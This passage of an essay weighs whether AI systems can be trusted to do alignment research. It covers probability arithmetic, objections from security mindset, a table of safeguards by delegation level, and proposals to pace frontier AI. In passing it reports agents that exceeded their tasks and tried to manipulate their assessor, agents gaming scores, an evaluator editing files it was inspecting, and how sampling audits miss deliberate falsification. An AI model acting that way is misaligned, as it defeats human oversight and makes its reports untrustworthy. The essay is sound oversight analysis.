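None of these claims follows from the one before it, and some are hard to test as worded. "The AI will report truthfully" is hard to test for the same reason as "nobody can guess the password". A more useful claim, which a developer can check, would be that the AI reported at least 190 of 200 faults that people had planted in test models and had no way to tell planted faults from real ones.

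The objection from security mindset therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to rely on delegation to solve alignment. They have to support every step of their argument, and badly needing a solution is not a reason to believe any of them. But the objection doesn't show that any step is false.

Delegation would have some value even if only the first two of the five steps succeeded. Developers would then have a way to find problems in a particular model, whether or not the findings carried over to another one.

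### Five conditions at 90%

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose someone considers each of the five conditions 90% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

If they stand or fall together, it is 90%. Independence isn't the worst case, either. If no two conditions ever fail together, the five 10% chances of failure add up, and the chance that everything holds is only 50%. In general,

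$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all hold}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of condition $i$ and the left-hand side counts as zero if it is negative. So a person can be confident about every step and still have anything from an even chance to a very good one.

The conditions are probably linked. An AI that hid its aims would violate the second condition, and might also hold back the findings that the fourth depends on. Links like this raise the chance that all the conditions hold to more than 59%, but they also make it more likely that several fail at once, leaving little to fall back on.

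Evidence about one condition changes the total. Suppose a test of the AI's honesty gives a pass 95% of the time if the second condition holds and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After a pass, the probability of that condition becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 0.97$$

and the total, if the conditions are independent, rises from 59% to 63%. After a fail, the condition drops to 39% and the total to 26%. If the five stand or fall together, the total becomes 97% or 39%. A pass achieves little because the tester was already confident, whereas a fail should change the plan.

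A probability of 90% is also generous for some conditions. Someone convinced by the pessimist's case about definitions might give the fourth condition 20%. The total then can't exceed 20%, and it is 13% if the conditions are independent. Doubling the fourth condition to 40% would double the total, while making any one of the others certain would raise it by only a ninth. Researchers who want to make delegation more promising should therefore work on the weakest condition, which is unlikely to be the one where AI agents are improving fastest.

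### Objections to the standard

Quintin Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security apply to machine learning at all (*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, 2023). Changing the order of the steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. For example, adding the random "salt" to a password after hashing instead of before makes the salt nearly useless. Experiments that join parts of two different neural networks suggest that these networks tolerate such changes much better. Pope thinks machine learning is a strange field in its own right, and that people should be wary of importing intuitions from any other.

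His more important argument is that training has no adversary. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that produces good values 99% of the time doesn't get worse with use, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. He also says that security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but it couldn't go back and interfere with the research that might have prevented it. He thinks researchers should aim for methods that don't create hostile systems, and that a method able to withstand any hostile intelligence is probably impossible.

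Pope is persuasive about choosing a training method, but the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of models trained. If a method works 99% of the time and developers use it on 100 models, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, assuming the failures are independent. How close such a method is to a solution depends on how much damage one bad model can do.

His argument is weaker when applied to delegation. An AI researcher already exists when people check its work, so it may be able to learn how the checks operate and avoid them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a 2026 episode involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of agents reportedly exceeded their tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system assessing them. Selection can also do damage without an adversary, as Yudkowsky's point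 about search implies. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment didn't need hostile aims to find ways of gaming the score that their designers hadn't predicted.

On children, a commenter under Pope's post argued that people behave decently largely because society enforces decency, and that they often treat weaker outsiders badly. An AI that had learned human standards perfectly might treat humans the same way.

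Another criticism is that refusing to delegate also rests on unproven assumptions. Suppose the alternative is for everyone to stop building stronger AI until human researchers have solved alignment. Companies and governments would have to agree to this, keep the agreement, and give the researchers enough time. If these conditions are independent and we assign each an invented 70% chance, the plan has a 34% chance of working. Both this plan and the one with a 59% chance fail the test of resting only on proven assumptions, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. The percentages don't settle the choice either, because people might recover from a broken agreement and try something else, whereas a failed handover to AI could be permanent.

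The best reply is that security mindset doesn't demand certainty. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the expert says that two true assumptions are better than one false one, and that a person may reasonably decide to believe an assumption after writing it down. She concedes that people with a security mindset sometimes fail, and claims only that it gives them a chance. People can use this version of security mindset to rank plans. A plan is better if people have tested more of its assumptions, if a design change could remove some of them, and if the consequences of a false one would be bearable.

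That last consideration is why the strictness should vary. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, who had worked at a fraud-prevention consultancy, pointed out that banks lose money to fraud every year and choose not to buy the elaborate protection their security experts want. This may be sensible, because the losses are a tiny part of the banks' costs and seem unlikely to grow a hundredfold. A few thousand wrong labels in a catalogue of millions of features are a similarly tolerable loss, but a wrong verdict on the aims of a model that will train its own successor could lead to much greater harm.

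### What to demand at each level

"Delegation" can mean anything from using a labelling program to letting a model judge its replacement. As the AI does more, people can check less of the work directly, and mistakes become harder to undo.

| Level | Evidence to demand first | Signs to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools, which do one fixed task such as labelling features | A measured error rate on features whose role people already know | Errors increase on a new model, or two unrelated tools often disagree |
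| Supervised agents, which run experiments that people approve and review | Accurate work on blind samples and on cases designed to fool the agent | Reviewers fall behind, or the agent reports a test it didn't run |
| Autonomous programmes, which choose their own questions for weeks at a time | Other agents reach the same conclusions independently, and reviewers catch most planted errors | Conclusions change with what the AI believes its grader wants |
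| Models studying their successors, whose findings affect training or release | All of the above, and evidence against scheming that the model had no part in producing | Any concealment, or a successor that improves by more than a preset limit |

For the first two levels, Barez and colleagues propose guardrails that a team could adopt now. Human experts would review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks had flagged. A person would investigate when repeated runs gave inconsistent explanations. Auditors would also build features with hidden activation patterns, designed to make the system give a wrong explanation. Every batch of findings would include an estimated error rate. Barez and colleagues consider overconfidence more dangerous than underconfidence.

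They would also divide the labour. The AI would find candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations and run routine causal checks. People would decide what to look for and what counts as a valid explanation, investigate the failures, and draw the conclusions. The team would agree in advance which findings always go to a person, such as a possible mechanism for deception.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate ordinary error, but it is poor at catching sabotage. If an AI falsifies one explanation in a million, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it. If it falsifies three, the sample still has an 86% chance of missing them all. Barez and colleagues compare six approaches to interpretability and rate the automated approach "low" on robustness to deception. Their guardrails are mostly what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, meaning defenses against attacks someone has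 already imagined. They're worth having, but if copies of one model do several layers of checking, those layers may fail together.

The equivalent of storing a hash would be an arrangement in which a false report can't do much harm. For instance, a developer could let an AI's findings count as grounds for delaying a release but never for approving one. The worst a false finding could then do is delay a release unnecessarily. This limits what delegation can achieve, because someone eventually has to approve a release on some other basis.

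Autonomous programmes need more than the guardrails provide. On open-ended work, today's agents don't meet the standard in the table, since those Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up early and drew confident negative conclusions. They come closer on problems that a program can score, if the score is hard to game. A team could let agents run such projects unattended but not use their conclusions in any decision about releasing a model until people have checked them.

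Models that study their successors create another danger, which Barez and colleagues call spurious feedback loops. If a model's findings help train the next model, which then does the interpretability research, an early mistake can become part of both the system and the tool for examining it. Scores may keep rising while understanding doesn't improve. One protection is a set of test cases that people keep out of training for every generation. Barez and colleagues also advise regulators to reassess old findings whenever the pipeline improves or the target model receives more training, so finding no problems in one version of a successor shouldn't count as evidence for the next.

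At this level, a developer should also avoid having to guess how fast things might go wrong. Yudkowsky suggests measuring how much a system has improved and suspending it once the improvement passes a set amount, until a programmer has checked what happened. The limit applies whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. He would also have the system wait for an operator's approval before it uses a new ability, because an operator who has to intervene to stop it may be too slow.

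Signs to stop are useful only if people write them down before the work starts and name someone with the power to act on them. The list should include events that seem harmless. The developers of the secure operating system OpenBSD treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole, even if nobody can see how an attacker would use it, because a crash shows that the system doesn't work as they believed. When Bai and colleagues' prototype evaluator edited the files it was inspecting, stricter prompts and permissions were a reasonable response. But if an agent judging a successor did the same, its developers should stop and find out why before relying on anything else it had reported.

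### Who wants to proceed, and how fast

The large AI companies mostly plan to go ahead with automating alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike, who co-led that effort and later moved to Anthropic, has since described a similar approach. According to Transformer, he doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people, but he thinks it is much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. In January 2026 he conceded that the field was still working "on easy mode", since its models weren't yet superhuman.

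Others accept automation reluctantly or with conditions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". Seth Herd, who debated the 2023 post with its author, warns that a chatbot's good behaviour is very little evidence of how a much more capable model will behave when working independently. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research crucial but wants people to achieve a good deal of alignment first. The 2023 post accepts narrow tools but not AI systems that examine themselves.

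A growing group wants to slow AI development without halting it. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to advance alignment. He proposed spending some of that time on interpretability. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back.

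Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. After a company trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei accepts that companies have long used AI for routine parts of development, but wants to set a limit well before a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

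Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes an exception for safety work. Interpretability is safety work, so a new model could presumably be used to interpret itself from its first day. That would help its developers find problems before they used it for anything else. But the same findings might show them how to improve the model, which the 2023 post warns about. The exception would be safer if it covered the research but not every use of the results. A finding that improved capabilities would then have to wait like any other improvement.

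Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports that METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a new generation would take a year without that help and six months with it, a 90-day wait would make that about nine months and a 14-day wait about six and a half. Even these figures overstate the delay, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

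Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughable. He calculates that if a model nobody can stop is six generations away, the waits would add 84 days in total. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days per generation would add 12 to 18 months, which at least approaches the year or two that Amodei hoped for, but Häggström would still reject them. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), the position that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Zvi Mowshowitz and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have replied in its defence.

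Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei explains neither why he believes companies can build it safely nor how he would notice if they couldn't. By the standard of a security mindset, this is a serious gap, because a promise to stop does little unless it comes with a list of observations that would trigger it.

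Mowshowitz also doubts that outside tests and audits will have much effect. He reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host independent evaluators but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

Amodei's proposals also include checkpoints, which resemble Yudkowsky's rule more closely than the waiting period does. A fixed wait works only if 60 or 90 days is enough. Under a checkpoint, developers could advance a model past a certain level of capability only once they had evidence of specific safety properties, however long that took. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose capabilities had outrun its safety. But Diario TI reports that the essay gives no values for the thresholds and leaves them to an agency. For a model that studies its successor, the agency would also have to decide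 what counts as evidence that the model isn't scheming, and interpretability can't yet supply that evidence reliably.
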